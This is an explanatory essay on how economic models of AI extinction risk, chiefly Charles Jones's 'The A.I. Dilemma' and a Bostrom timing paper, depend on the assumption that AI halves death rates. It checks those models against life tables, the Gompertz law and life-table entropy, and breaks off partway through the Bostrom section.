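# How much AI risk models assume advanced AI will cut death rates

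## Death rates, life expectancy and the risk cutoff

Advanced AI may bring large benefits to the people who live to see them, but it also carries some chance of killing everyone. Several economists and philosophers have modeled this trade-off to find the highest risk of extinction that the benefits would justify. Their answers depend heavily on how much they assume AI would lower ordinary death rates.

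In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) considers a case in which AI only makes people richer, by raising economic growth from 2% a year to 10%. Under one of Jones's standard settings, society should then accept a one-time extinction risk of up to about 5%. If AI also halves death rates and nothing else changes, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. About five-sixths of the 29% therefore comes from the assumed fall in death rates, which Jones presents as a scenario rather than an estimate.

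### Why mortality weighs so much

For any one person, dying in an extinction event is much the same as dying of a heart attack, so the probabilities of the two can be added. Jones describes the two risks as being "in the same units". If someone faces a 1% chance of dying each year, and AI brings a 0.5% yearly chance of extinction but halves the ordinary risk to 0.5%, the total is still 1%. The person's odds of surviving the next ten or fifty years are unchanged.

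Extra consumption is in different units, and each additional dollar is worth less as people get richer. Economists call the rate of this decline the curvature of utility, or gamma. When gamma is above 1, even infinite consumption has a finite value. Jones starts from the estimate that a year of life is worth around $250,000 to a typical American, or about six times average yearly consumption of $40,000. With gamma at 2 (the setting behind the 5% and the 29%), a year at today's living standards is worth 6 units and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7. Unlimited wealth therefore makes each year about a sixth better, while doubling lifespan gives people twice as many years.

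The two kinds of risk are equivalent only from the individual's point of view. In Jones's model, a tenth of the population dying is exactly as bad as a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies. Jones grants that many people would find the second much worse, and that the acceptable risk would probably be lower in a model based on their view.

### The risk cutoff

The risk cutoff is the highest one-time chance of human extinction at which a model still favors using AI. In the simplest version only expected years of life count. Say people live 100 years on average without AI and 200 years if AI goes well, and let x be the chance that it kills everyone at the start. The two options break even when

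(1 − x) × 200 = 100

x = 1 − 100/200 = 50%

If the risk is below 50%, using AI adds to expected years of life, and above 50% it subtracts from them. If successful AI lengthened life only from 100 years to 110, the same calculation would give a cutoff of 9%. More elaborate models also set the cutoff at one minus the ratio of the future's value without AI to its value with AI, but they don't measure that value in plain years. Jones's planner gives less weight to later years, which is the main reason that doubling life expectancy gives a cutoff of 29% rather than 50%.

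The figures of 100 and 200 are Jones's own, and they rely on a simplified assumption about how people die.

### Measuring death rates and length of life

The death rate, or mortality hazard, is the chance that a person alive now dies within a year. Demographers usually give it by age. In *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), it is 0.22% at age 40, 0.88% at 60, 4.6% at 80 and 13.8% at 90.

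Period life expectancy is the average length of life for people who face a single year's death rates at every age. Statisticians calculate it by applying that year's rates to 100,000 imaginary newborns, age by age, until all have died. At American rates for 2024, 553 die before their first birthday, leaving 99,447 to face the risk at age one, and the average life for the whole group is 79.0 years. A real baby born in 2024 will face the death rates of 2084 at age 60. Because period life expectancy uses only one year's rates, a bad year can distort it. The American figure fell between 2019 and 2021, mostly because of COVID-19, although the pandemic hardly shortened the lives that babies born in those years can expect.

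Cohort life expectancy follows people born in one year and counts later changes in death rates. Because most of those changes lie in the future, it always contains a forecast. In *Past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026), Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives girls born in the UK in 2024 a period life expectancy of 83.3 years and a cohort life expectancy of 90.2. For boys, the figures are 79.4 and 86.9. A gap of this size is normal. ONS puts it at around 8 to 10 years for people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000.

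A prediction that AI will "double life expectancy" by a certain date could refer to either period or cohort life expectancy. The first would require death rates to collapse by that date, while the second would only require that children alive by then eventually benefit from such a collapse. For example, a treatment for aging that arrives in 2060 would not change period life expectancy in 2030, but it could add a great deal to the cohort life expectancy of children born in 2030, who will be only 30 when it arrives.

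### The constant death rate assumption

Jones's model assumes a constant death rate, meaning that people face the same yearly risk of death at every age, instead of using either kind of table. Life expectancy is then one divided by that risk, so a death rate of 1% a year means a life expectancy of 100 years, and 0.5% means 200. (If the yearly risk is m, the share of people still alive after t years is e^(−mt), and life expectancy is the area under that curve, 1/m.)

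Economists like this assumption because it keeps the algebra short. A constant risk of death enters the formulas exactly as a discount rate does, so the modeler can add it to any other discounting of the future. The idea goes back to Olivier Blanchard's 1985 "perpetual youth" model, which *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a paper on extinction risk and discounting, calls "elegant (even if not fully realistic)". Nobody in such a model ages, so a 90-year-old can expect to live another 100 years, the same as a newborn.

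Set beside the American table for 2024, a constant rate of 1% looks like this:

| Age | Actual chance of dying within a year | Share still alive, actual | Share still alive at a constant 1% | Average years left, actual | Average years left at a constant 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07% | 99% | 82% | 59.7 | 100 |
| 40 | 0.22% | 96% | 67% | 41.0 | 100 |
| 60 | 0.88% | 89% | 55% | 23.6 | 100 |
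| 80 | 4.6% | 59% | 45% | 9.4 | 100 |
| 90 | 13.8% | 26% | 41% | 4.6 | 100 |

Americans reach a 1% annual risk of death at about age 62. In the model, a 20-year-old faces roughly fourteen times the real risk, and a 90-year-old roughly a fourteenth of it. These errors matter when estimating what happens if death rates fall by half, because the answer depends on how steeply risk climbs with age, though they might cancel out for some other purposes.

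### The Gompertz law

Adult death rates rise exponentially with age, doubling about every eight years. This pattern is called the Gompertz law, after the English actuary Benjamin Gompertz, who described it in 1825. The death rate at age x is αe^(βx), where α sets the overall level of risk and β sets how fast it rises with age. A β of about 0.087 gives a doubling time of eight years.

The American table fits the law fairly well. Between ages 40 and 90, the yearly risk of death rises from 0.22% to 13.8%, which is six doublings in fifty years, or one every 8.4 years. The doubling is slower than that before 60 and faster after 80. The law doesn't hold in childhood, when risk falls from 0.55% in the first year of life to 0.01% at age ten before it starts to rise.

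Death rates also seem to rise with age at much the same pace in populations with very different levels of health. *Deciphering death*, a commentary on Gompertz's original paper, reports a comparison of India in 1900, Mexico in 1940, Sweden in 1949 and the United States at three dates between 1900 and 1950. Mortality earlier in life differed enormously among them, but after 40, death rates doubled about every eight years in every case.

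### Three meanings of "AI halves mortality"

A constant death rate is a single number, and halving it doubles life expectancy. When the risk of death rises with age, "AI halves mortality" could mean at least three different things, with very different effects on how long people live.

The most literal reading of halving death rates is that the risk of death halves at every age. In Gompertz's terms, the level of risk drops but the slope, which describes how fast risk rises with age, stays the same. Since risk doubles about every eight years, halving it gives everyone the risk of someone about eight years younger and adds about eight years to American life expectancy. Demographers sometimes describe ordinary progress in this way too. *A new parametric model to assess delay and compression of mortality* recounts that John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney proposed treating a fall in death rates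 as a shift of the whole schedule to higher ages.

Slower aging would lower the slope instead. If people aged at half speed from age 40 onward, a 90-year-old would have the death rate of today's 65-year-old. Their yearly risk would be 1.3%, compared with 6.9% if death rates were halved and 13.8% now. A 40-year-old would gain nothing at first because the benefit builds up over the years, but applied to the American table, half-speed aging would raise the average time left at 40 from 41 years to about 68. *Strong inhibition of insulin/IGF-1 signaling in early-mid adulthood compresses morbidity*, a 2026 study of worms, draws the same contrast using survival curves. A lower level roughly shifts the curve to later ages, while a lower slope roughly stretches it, spreading deaths over a wider range of ages.

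A flatter slope may not mean that bodies are aging more slowly, though researchers have long read it that way. In *Slowed Gompertzian ageing in long-lived C. elegans results from expansion of decrepitude*, Zhang and Gems (2026) found that treatments in nematode worms flattened the slope by lengthening the period of frailty among the longer-lived worms. Drops in the level of mortality went along with longer healthy life. This result is only from worms, but it is a reason not to infer the biology from death rates alone.

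The third possibility is that AI eliminates particular diseases, which is how people usually picture medical progress. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones suggests that AI might cure cancer and heart disease. According to *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026), heart disease caused 694,708 of the 3,094,593 American deaths in 2025 and cancer caused 622,832, together about 43%. Unintentional injury, the third leading cause, brings the total to just under 49%, so eliminating all three would not quite have halved that year's deaths.

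The gain also would not fully last, because people saved from one disease are still exposed to all the others, at ages when those risks are rising fast. As a rough estimate, if heart disease and cancer together caused the same 43% of deaths at every age, and survivors faced the remaining causes at unchanged rates, curing both would give people the death rates of those a little under seven years younger. The real pattern varies by age, but it would have to be very different for the gain to reach a hundred years.

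The SIEPR article treats curing cancer and heart disease, cutting mortality in half, and possibly living to 200 as one prospect. Under the constant death rate assumption, halving mortality does amount to living to 200. In an actual population, curing both diseases would cut mortality by slightly less than half, and even halving it would leave life expectancy far below 200 years.

### The main assumptions about AI

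Jones assumes that AI cuts a constant death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), assumes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, forecasts that "powerful AI" could double the human lifespan. By this he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies.

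## Jones's growth model: AI halves the death rate

Jones built two models in *The A.I. Dilemma*, and only the second includes death rates. In the first, economic growth alone can justify only a small extinction risk.

In the first model, society chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as the growth rate exceeds the extinction risk times the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. At these rates, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, compared with about six times today.

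The time it takes to get from six to ten depends on gamma. At a gamma of 1 (log utility), it takes 40 years of AI and a 55-fold rise in consumption, and the total risk of extinction is one in three. At a gamma of 2, it takes four and a half years and a 57% rise in consumption, and the total risk is 4%. If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% risk of extinction a year, society shouldn't turn it on at either gamma.

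In *AI and Economic Growth*, a 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones rejected the log utility behind the one-in-three result as a description of personal preferences, saying "there's no way I would take a one in three chance." That leaves gammas of 2 or 3. At those values, growth justifies very little risk, but longer lives could make a large difference.

### The welfare function

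In the second model, a planner chooses once between two futures. Without AI, consumption per person grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, forever. With AI, there is a one-time chance δ that everyone dies at the start. Otherwise, consumption immediately starts growing faster, and in some versions the death rate drops at the same time. The planner can't wait for a safer AI. Jones grants that delay may be better while the risk can still be reduced, and says calculations like these apply once it can't be.

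The planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date, giving less weight to later dates:

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) × N(t) × u(c(t)) dt

Here N(t) is the number of people alive, u(c) is the value of a year lived at consumption c, and ρ (rho) is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Population grows at rate b − m, the birth rate minus the death rate, and consumption grows at rate g.

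A year of life with consumption c is worth u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and being dead counts as zero. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and rises towards zero as people get richer, so a year can never be worth more than ū.

Since everything grows at a constant rate, the integral has a short solution. For a gamma of 2, with today's consumption set to 1, welfare per person alive today is

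U = ū/(ρ − b + m) − 1/(ρ − b + m + g)

The first term is what welfare would be if everyone had unlimited consumption from the start. The second subtracts the welfare people lose because their consumption is limited. Faster growth can only shrink the second term, which is already small, while a lower death rate raises the first.

Using AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × U(AI) is greater than U(no AI). The risk cutoff is the δ at which the two are equal:

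δ* = 1 − U(no AI)/U(AI)

### The inputs

Jones values a year of life at six times average consumption, based on the roughly $10 million that economists typically assign to the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones keeps the $10 million but updates consumption per person from $40,000 to $56,000, which would lower the ratio to about 4.5. This hardly changes the cutoff when AI halves death rates, raising it from 29% to about 30% at a gamma of 2.

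American growth has averaged 2% a year over the past 150 years. Jones deliberately chose a generous 10% for growth with AI, and estimates that in a standard growth model this rate would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argued that growth could well accelerate, but that "weak links", the tasks machines can't do, would delay the large gains. In the 2023 model, by contrast, growth jumps to 10% immediately, and any improvement in health is also immediate.

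In the model, the death rate starts at 1% a year and AI cuts it to 0.5%. As an average over all ages, 1% is realistic, since roughly 3.1 million Americans died in 2025, about 0.9% of the population. The assumption that the rate would stay at 1% forever without AI is less realistic. In that scenario, consumption keeps growing at its historical pace but medicine stops making progress, so the whole difference between 1% and 0.5% counts as an effect of AI.

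The last input is the planner's discount rate minus the birth rate, ρ − b, which Jones sets at 1%. Adding the death rate gives an effective discount rate of 2% without AI and 1.5% if AI halves mortality.

### Working out one cutoff by hand

At a gamma of 2, a year at today's consumption is worth ū − 1. Jones needs that to equal 6, so ū is 7. The welfare totals are then:

No AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325

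AI with 10% growth: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

AI with 10% growth and half the death rate: 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.0

With 10% growth alone, the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 1 − 325/458.0, or 29.0%. If AI halves the death rate but growth stays at 2%, the cutoff is 25.8%, so the faster growth makes little difference once people live longer.

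The same method gives the rest of Jones's table:

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The infinite-consumption columns describe a "singularity", in which AI gives everyone unlimited wealth on the first day. In the top row, where utility is almost logarithmic, wealth matters most, and halving the death rate adds less than two points to a cutoff that is already very high. In the other two rows, longer lives account for most of the acceptable risk.

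Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At a gamma of 2, a 10% risk is about twice what growth alone can justify, but only about a third of what growth and halved mortality can justify together. For anyone who takes the survey's median as the true risk, the assumption about death rates therefore largely determines whether the growth model favors using AI. The assumption matters less to someone who thinks the risk is 1%, the benchmark in Jones's 2025 paper, because growth alone would justify that risk.

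### Why halving the death rate outweighs infinite consumption

At a gamma of 2, unlimited wealth can raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7, a gap of one-seventh of the maximum. Even without AI, consumption growing at 2% a year would double every 35 years, and doubling it raises the value of a year to 6.5. After discounting, this growth closes half of the gap, so AI can add only the other half. Half of one-seventh is 7.1%, the cutoff for infinite consumption.

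A longer life has no such ceiling in the model. With a constant death rate of 1% and a discount rate of 1%, a person can expect 1/0.02, or 50, discounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. That change alone gives a cutoff of 1 − 50/67, or 25%, however much people care about consumption. This is why the results for gammas of 2 and 3 are so close once AI halves mortality.

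This calculation is behind Jones's point that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". In the San Francisco talk, Jones said, "I don't care what kills me, I care about not dying." Notes from a 2023 lecture by Jones at Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, describe the trade as "lives vs lives" rather than "lives vs consumption".

The comparison assumes a fixed ceiling on how much a year of life can be worth. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a summary and extension of Jones's paper, reports an objection by the economist Philip Trammell. Someone with unlimited money can probably live better today than a thousand years ago, because they can buy better medicines, foods and machines. If AI keeps inventing things worth having, the ceiling may rise over time, and Jones's model would then understate the benefits of growth. Those benefits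 would have to be several times larger to match the effect of halving the death rate.

### Less discounting and a growing population

If AI doesn't change death rates, someone who cares more about future generations accepts less extinction risk in Jones's model, since extinction would deprive all of them of their lives. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45% and recalculates the cutoffs for infinite consumption. The cutoff drops from 7.1% to 3.1% at a gamma of 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% at a gamma of 3.

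If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoffs rise instead, from 30.4% to 91.2% at a gamma of 2 and from 26.9% to 91.0% at a gamma of 3. A planner who discounts the future very little should then accept about a 90% chance of human extinction in return for lowering the death rate by half a percentage point.

The effective discount rate is 0.55% without AI (−0.45% plus the 1% death rate) and 0.05% with it (−0.45% plus 0.5%). Dividing by a rate eleven times smaller makes the future about eleven times as valuable, which gives a cutoff of 1 − 1/11, or 91%. This figure depends on the −0.45%, which Jones chose to keep the totals finite. A value closer to −0.5% would push the cutoff arbitrarily close to 100%.

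Most of that elevenfold increase comes from additional people. The model holds births per person constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster permanently. Half a percentage point of extra growth makes the population about 65% larger after a century and twelve times as large after five centuries. Total utilitarianism adds up the well-being of everyone who lives, so all those additional people count in AI's favor.

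The baseline cutoffs can be obtained without this effect. Setting the birth rate to zero and ρ to 1% gives the same 29.0%, and the planner then counts only people who are already alive, with a modest discount on their later years. The 91% can't be interpreted this way because it uses a value of −0.45% for ρ − b, which requires a birth rate higher than the planner's discount rate, unless the planner values later years more than earlier ones. With a birth rate of 1% and a discount rate of 0.55%, for instance, the population would stay constant without AI and grow by 0.5% a year with it.

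Jones raises the fixed birth rate as a possible concern and answers it with a second example. Suppose that N people are born every year whatever happens, each lives for LE years, and the planner doesn't discount the future at all. Welfare in the long run is

W = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c)

If AI doubles life expectancy, the planner breaks even when 1 − δ is one half, so the cutoff is 50%. The population still doubles, but only because each person lives twice as long, since there are no additional births.

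Jones concludes from this that the fixed birth rate "is not important". The direction of the result does hold, since a planner who cares about the distant future still accepts a great deal of risk for longer lives. But the planner accepts much less risk when the number of births no longer rises, with the cutoff falling from above 90% to 50%. The second example also compares only the eventual steady states and omits the decades it would take for longer lives to build up a larger population, though those decades count for little without discounting.

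### The figures Jones has quoted since

The results above come from the November 2023 working paper. The journal version, Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. The figures Jones has given in public since the working paper are somewhat lower. In a May 2024 article that SIEPR republished, Jones said that halving mortality takes the acceptable risk "from 4 percent to 25 percent or even more". In the San Francisco talk in September 2025, the acceptable risk for growth alone was 2% at a gamma of 2 and 0.5% at a gamma of 3. Halving mortality raised the figure at a gamma of 3 from 0.5% to 25%. Slides from a month later, Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give "2% or less" for growth alone and 25% with mortality halved.

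| | Working paper, 2023 | Jones's talks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth alone, gamma 2 | 4.9% | about 2% |
| Growth alone, gamma 3 | 1.9% | about 0.5% |
| Growth and half the death rate, gamma 3 | 26.5% | about 25% |

A change to the model probably explains the difference. Houlden describes a version with two discount rates, one for how people weigh their own later years and another for how the planner weighs later generations. If both rates are 1% and the number of births is the same with or without AI, the cutoffs for growth alone are 2.2% at a gamma of 2 and 0.5% at a gamma of 3. Halving the death rate raises them to 26.7% and 25.4%. These are very close to the figures in the talks.

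Growth matters less in this version because later generations, who would be rich even without AI, get more weight. Longer lives keep their value because every generation gets them. The mortality assumption therefore matters more than it did in the working paper. At a gamma of 3, halving the death rate multiplies the acceptable risk by about fifty, compared with fourteen before.

The new version also makes the 91% figure less compelling. According to the October 2025 slides, the planner would accept a risk of about 25% in exchange for halved mortality even without discounting later generations at all. Giving more weight to the distant future raises the risk cutoff above 90% only when lower mortality also keeps increasing the population.

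### Jones's grounds for the halving

Jones gives two reasons to expect lower death rates. The first is that people already use AI to predict how proteins fold, discover drugs and evaluate images. Jones mentions these uses in a single sentence as early signs, and doesn't say how many deaths they have prevented or might prevent.

The second reason is based on the assumption that AI could raise growth to 10% a year. Such an AI would be inventing things at an extraordinary rate, and Jones thinks some of those inventions would "surely" reduce mortality. Cures for cancer and heart disease are the usual examples.

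This is a good argument that death rates would fall, but it doesn't show by how much. It is as consistent with a reduction of 5% as with one of 50%. Faster growth also doesn't imply that medicine would advance as fast as the rest of the economy. Growth of 10% could come mostly from software, energy and manufacturing, while new drugs still had to go through years of human trials.

Jones has never presented the halving as a forecast. In the San Francisco talk, Jones called it "very speculative" and said that "10% growth was pretty speculative too". According to the 2024 article, Jones also cautioned that none of the results are predictive or prescriptive. The working paper's stated aim is to show which assumptions drive the answer, and a round number like one half suits that purpose. It is a weaker basis for claiming that society should accept a one-in-four chance of extinction, because that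 figure is no more reliable than the guess that AI would halve the death rate.

The working paper also notes that cutting the death rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, "so this is a large change". In a real population, the same cut would add only about eight years.

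## What halving death rates at every age does to life expectancy

Halving the death rate adds a hundred years to life expectancy in Jones's model but only about eight in a real population, because people in the model don't age. Under the Gompertz law, people whose risk has halved still age, so they reach today's death rates several years later.

To see how many years, write the Gompertz death rate as a·e^(bx), with a for the level and b for the slope. Halving a gives

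(a/2) × e^(bx) = a × e^(b(x − ln 2/b))

The right-hand side is the original death rate of someone (ln 2)/b years younger. If b is 0.09, that is 0.693/0.09, or 7.7 years, so a 70-year-old would face roughly the risk that a 62-year-old faces now.

Life expectancy rises by almost exactly the same amount. When a is small, it is close to

(ln(b/a) − 0.577)/b

With *a* at 0.00005 and *b* at 0.09, life expectancy is 76.9 years. Halving *a* raises it to 84.6. These figures, and all the results below for halved, slowed or frozen mortality, are illustrative calculations, not published estimates.

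The exact gain depends on how steeply death rates rise with age, and estimates of this differ a little. *A mathematical model that predicts human biological age from physiological traits* found that death rates in UK Biobank, a large British health study, doubled every 7.7 years for both men and women. Spiegelhalter (2016), in *How old are you, really?*, put the doubling time at roughly seven years for England and Wales. Halving death rates would therefore add seven to eight years to life expectancy.

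Spiegelhalter uses the same formula to express health risks as years of age. People who smoke 20 cigarettes a day have a death rate about 2.2 times that of non-smokers, which is like being eight years older. On this scale, an AI that halved everyone's death rate would have a slightly smaller effect than the difference between a heavy smoker and a non-smoker.

### Halving the American death rates for 2024

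A real life table gives nearly the same answer. If the death rate halves at every age, the share of people surviving to any given age becomes the square root of what it was. In the 2024 table by Arias and colleagues, 59.0% of newborns reach 80, and with halved rates 76.8% would. The share reaching 100 would rise from 2.1% to 14.5%. Adding up the years lived at each age gives these averages:

| Age | Average years left at 2024 death rates | Average years left with every rate halved |
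|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.0 | 86.8 |
| 20 | 59.7 | 67.3 |
| 40 | 41.0 | 48.0 |
| 65 | 19.7 | 25.2 |
| 80 | 9.4 | 13.4 |

Halving death rates at every age adds just under eight years to a newborn's life expectancy, but only about four to an 80-year-old's. It gives an 80-year-old the same risk of dying as a 73-year-old today, and 73-year-olds have a remaining life expectancy only four and a half years longer than 80-year-olds.

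The match at birth is close even though the Gompertz formula is badly wrong about children. It gives a risk of death in the first year of life of about 0.005%, but the actual figure is 0.55%. It also misses what Spiegelhalter calls a "risk-taking" bulge between 15 and 25, which is most visible in young men. These errors have little effect on the match because only about 1% of Americans die before 20, and halving those deaths accounts for about 0.4 years of the total gain.

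### What it would take to double life expectancy

Since a enters the formula for life expectancy only through its logarithm, each further halving adds another 7.7 years. Under a constant death rate, each halving doubles whatever came before:

| Number of halvings | Death rates compared with the start | Life expectancy, Gompertz | Life expectancy, constant rate starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 77 | 100 |
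| 1 | 1/2 | 85 | 200 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 92 | 400 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 100 | 800 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 115 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 154 | 102,400 |

Doubling a life expectancy of 77 by cutting death rates by the same proportion at every age takes ten halvings, or roughly a thousandfold cut. In the American life table, that would reduce a 90-year-old's yearly risk of death from 13.8% to 0.013%, about the risk a 12-year-old faces today. Even three halvings, which would cut the death rate at each age by seven-eighths, would only raise life expectancy to 100, the starting value in Jones's model.

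The thousandfold figure is an extrapolation that assumes death rates keep climbing at the same pace to age 150 and beyond. Researchers disagree about whether that pace holds even among the oldest people alive now. Some studies have found that the rise slows at advanced ages, while more recent ones have not, according to WordDisk's encyclopedia article *Gompertz–Makeham law of mortality*.

Doubling life expectancy would take a smaller cut if death rates reached a plateau. If the death rate stopped rising at about age 106, when people face a 50% chance of dying each year, a cut of about fortyfold would be enough, which is still between five and six halvings. The cut could be smaller because anyone who lived past 106 would face a constant death rate. A single halving would add about the same eight years with or without the plateau, because so few people would live to reach it.

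### Lowering the slope

Halving the slope, b, has a much larger effect. If a stays at 0.00005 and b falls from 0.09 to 0.045, life expectancy rises from 77 years to about 138. Everyone then has the death rate that someone half their age had before, as if they had aged at half speed from birth.

However, halving the slope is a much larger change than halving the level. With half the slope, an 80-year-old's death rate falls by 97%, from 6.7% a year to less than 0.2%. A 10% lower slope is a fairer comparison. It raises life expectancy to about 84 years, nearly as much as halving every death rate does. The 10% lower slope cuts death rates by less than half before age 77 and by more than half afterwards, so most of the benefit comes at the ages when most people die.

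Aging at half speed from birth would leave life expectancy a little short of the 154 years needed to double it. People would spend twice as long at each level of risk, so more of them would die before reaching the next. Also halving the resulting death rate at every age would offset this exactly, and life expectancy would double.

The level and the slope may not move independently. The Society of Actuaries Research Institute's *Compensation Effect of Mortality as a Challenge to Life Extension* (2023) describes a pattern in which populations with lower initial mortality have steeper slopes, so death rates converge across populations at advanced ages. Under this pattern, a given cut in initial mortality would add less to life expectancy. For example, if AI halved the death rate at birth but the reduction shrank steadily to zero by age 95, life expectancy would rise by about two years, compared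 with nearly eight if death rates halved at every age.

The pattern may be partly a statistical artifact. Sorci and Faivre (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death*, warn that estimates of the two parameters are strongly correlated, which makes it hard to tell a difference in the rate of aging from a difference in the level of adult mortality. They also find that the slope, the rate at which overall mortality rises with age, is relatively constant across human populations and over time. If so, past medical progress has mostly changed the level, and there is little precedent for the larger gains that would come from a lower slope.

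### Freezing the death rate at 70

An extreme case is a treatment that stops the risk of death from rising with age, without making anyone healthier than they were when they received it. An American who turns 70 has a 1.8% chance of dying within a year and can expect to live another 16 years. If that annual risk stayed at 1.8%, 70-year-olds would live about another 55 years on average, to around 125, although half would die by about 108.

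Because of this, freezing is worth less than halving at first:

| From age 70 | Die within 10 years | Die within 20 years | Average years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 death rates | 24% | 67% | 16 |
| Every rate halved | 13% | 43% | 21 |
| Rate frozen at its age-70 level | 17% | 31% | 55 |

Halving death rates saves more lives than freezing them over the first ten years, but fewer over twenty. Most of freezing's advantage in average lifespan comes after that, so the difference between the two would be much smaller in a model that heavily discounts later years than in the final column.

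If people's death rate doesn't rise with age, halving it doubles their remaining life expectancy, from 55 years to about 110. Jones's inference from halved mortality to a 200-year life is correct for a population that has already stopped aging. In the model, everyone has stopped aging before AI arrives, so the starting point already includes that benefit, and halving death rates with AI produces an unusually large gain.

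### Life table entropy

Demographers have a general measure of how much life expectancy responds to a proportional change in death rates. They call it life table entropy, or H, and it gives the percentage by which life expectancy rises when death rates fall by 1% at every age. *Cross-sectional Average Length of Life Entropy (ℋCAL)* credits the proposal to Nathan Keyfitz, who built on earlier work by Leser. If l(x) is the share of people who survive to age x,

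H = −∫ l(x) ln l(x) dx / ∫ l(x) dx

The numerator of the fraction is the average number of years people lose by dying, and the denominator is life expectancy. The years a person loses are the years that others of the same age can expect to live. In the American table, someone who dies at 80 loses 9.4 years, and a newborn who dies loses 79.

If the death rate is the same at every age, people of any age can expect to live as many more years as a newborn, so anyone who dies loses a full life expectancy. H is then 1, and a 1% cut in death rates raises life expectancy by 1%. If everyone died at exactly the same age, H would be zero, because saving someone from death at that age would gain them no time.

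Modern populations are much closer to the second case. *Life Expectancy Decompositions* (2017), a set of university course notes, gives an H of about 0.134 for American women in 2013, so cutting all their death rates by 10% would add roughly 1.1 years. For the whole American population in 2024, the average loss at death is about 11.8 years, and dividing that by the life expectancy of 79.0 years gives an H of 0.15. A 1% fall in death rates would lengthen the average life by about six weeks.

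H is accurate only for small changes in death rates. Multiplying 0.15 by 50% gives a gain of 7.5%, or 5.9 years, from halving death rates, which is about two years too low. The estimate is low because, as death rates fall, each further reduction of the same absolute size is a larger share of the remaining mortality. Correcting for this adds far too little to double life expectancy.

Entropy used to be higher because more people died young. *Dynamics of life expectancy and life span equality* (Aburto et al., 2020) reports that record life expectancy has risen from 46 years among Swedish women in 1840 to above 87 among Japanese women today, and that ages at death have become more alike. Preventing a child's death can add most of a lifetime, but in the 2024 American life table, 78% of deaths occur after 70, when people have an average of 16 years or less left.

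*The threshold age of the lifetable entropy* proves that saving lives below a certain age reduces H, while saving them above that age increases it. The long fall in H therefore reflects how much of the past improvement went to the young. Sorci and Faivre found a similar pattern in deaths from particular causes in 12 high-income countries between 1955 and 2020. Ages at death became more concentrated almost entirely because fewer people died early in life, and the level and slope of adult mortality contributed little.

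The same percentage cut in death rates now raises life expectancy by a smaller percentage than it did when many children died. *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, a 2024 paper, cites this change, measured as entropy, and mortality trends in the longest-lived populations as evidence that life expectancy has become progressively harder to raise. Fight Aging!, a website that favors research on life extension, quotes the paper's abstract in *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* and replies that a biotech industry aimed at the causes of aging should make much faster progress than one that treats its symptoms.

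Entropy gives no basis for choosing between them, because it measures the effect of lowering the existing mortality curve proportionally, not of changing its slope. It is evidence against expecting halved death rates to double lifespan, since that would require an H several times higher than that of any modern rich country.

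## Bostrom's timing model: a life expectancy of 1,400 years

Bostrom's 2026 working paper assumes a much larger change than halving death rates, with rejuvenation giving people of every age the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On that assumption, launching superintelligence today would raise the average person's expected years of life even if it had a 96% chance of killing everyone.

The paper is partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI safety researchers whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people already die every day, so delay also leads to deaths. The paper compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation now or wait for a possibly better surgeon and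 risk dying first.

The calculation counts only people alive today. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. An impersonal view would also give weight to everyone who might live in the future, and Bostrom left that analysis for later work.

### How the paper reaches 97%

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left, which Bostrom calculates by subtracting the median age of the world's population (a little over 30) from global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounding. With it, they have about 1,400 years (1/0.0007), assuming their annual risk of death stays at about 0.07%. That is within the 0.05% to 0.08% range for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries.

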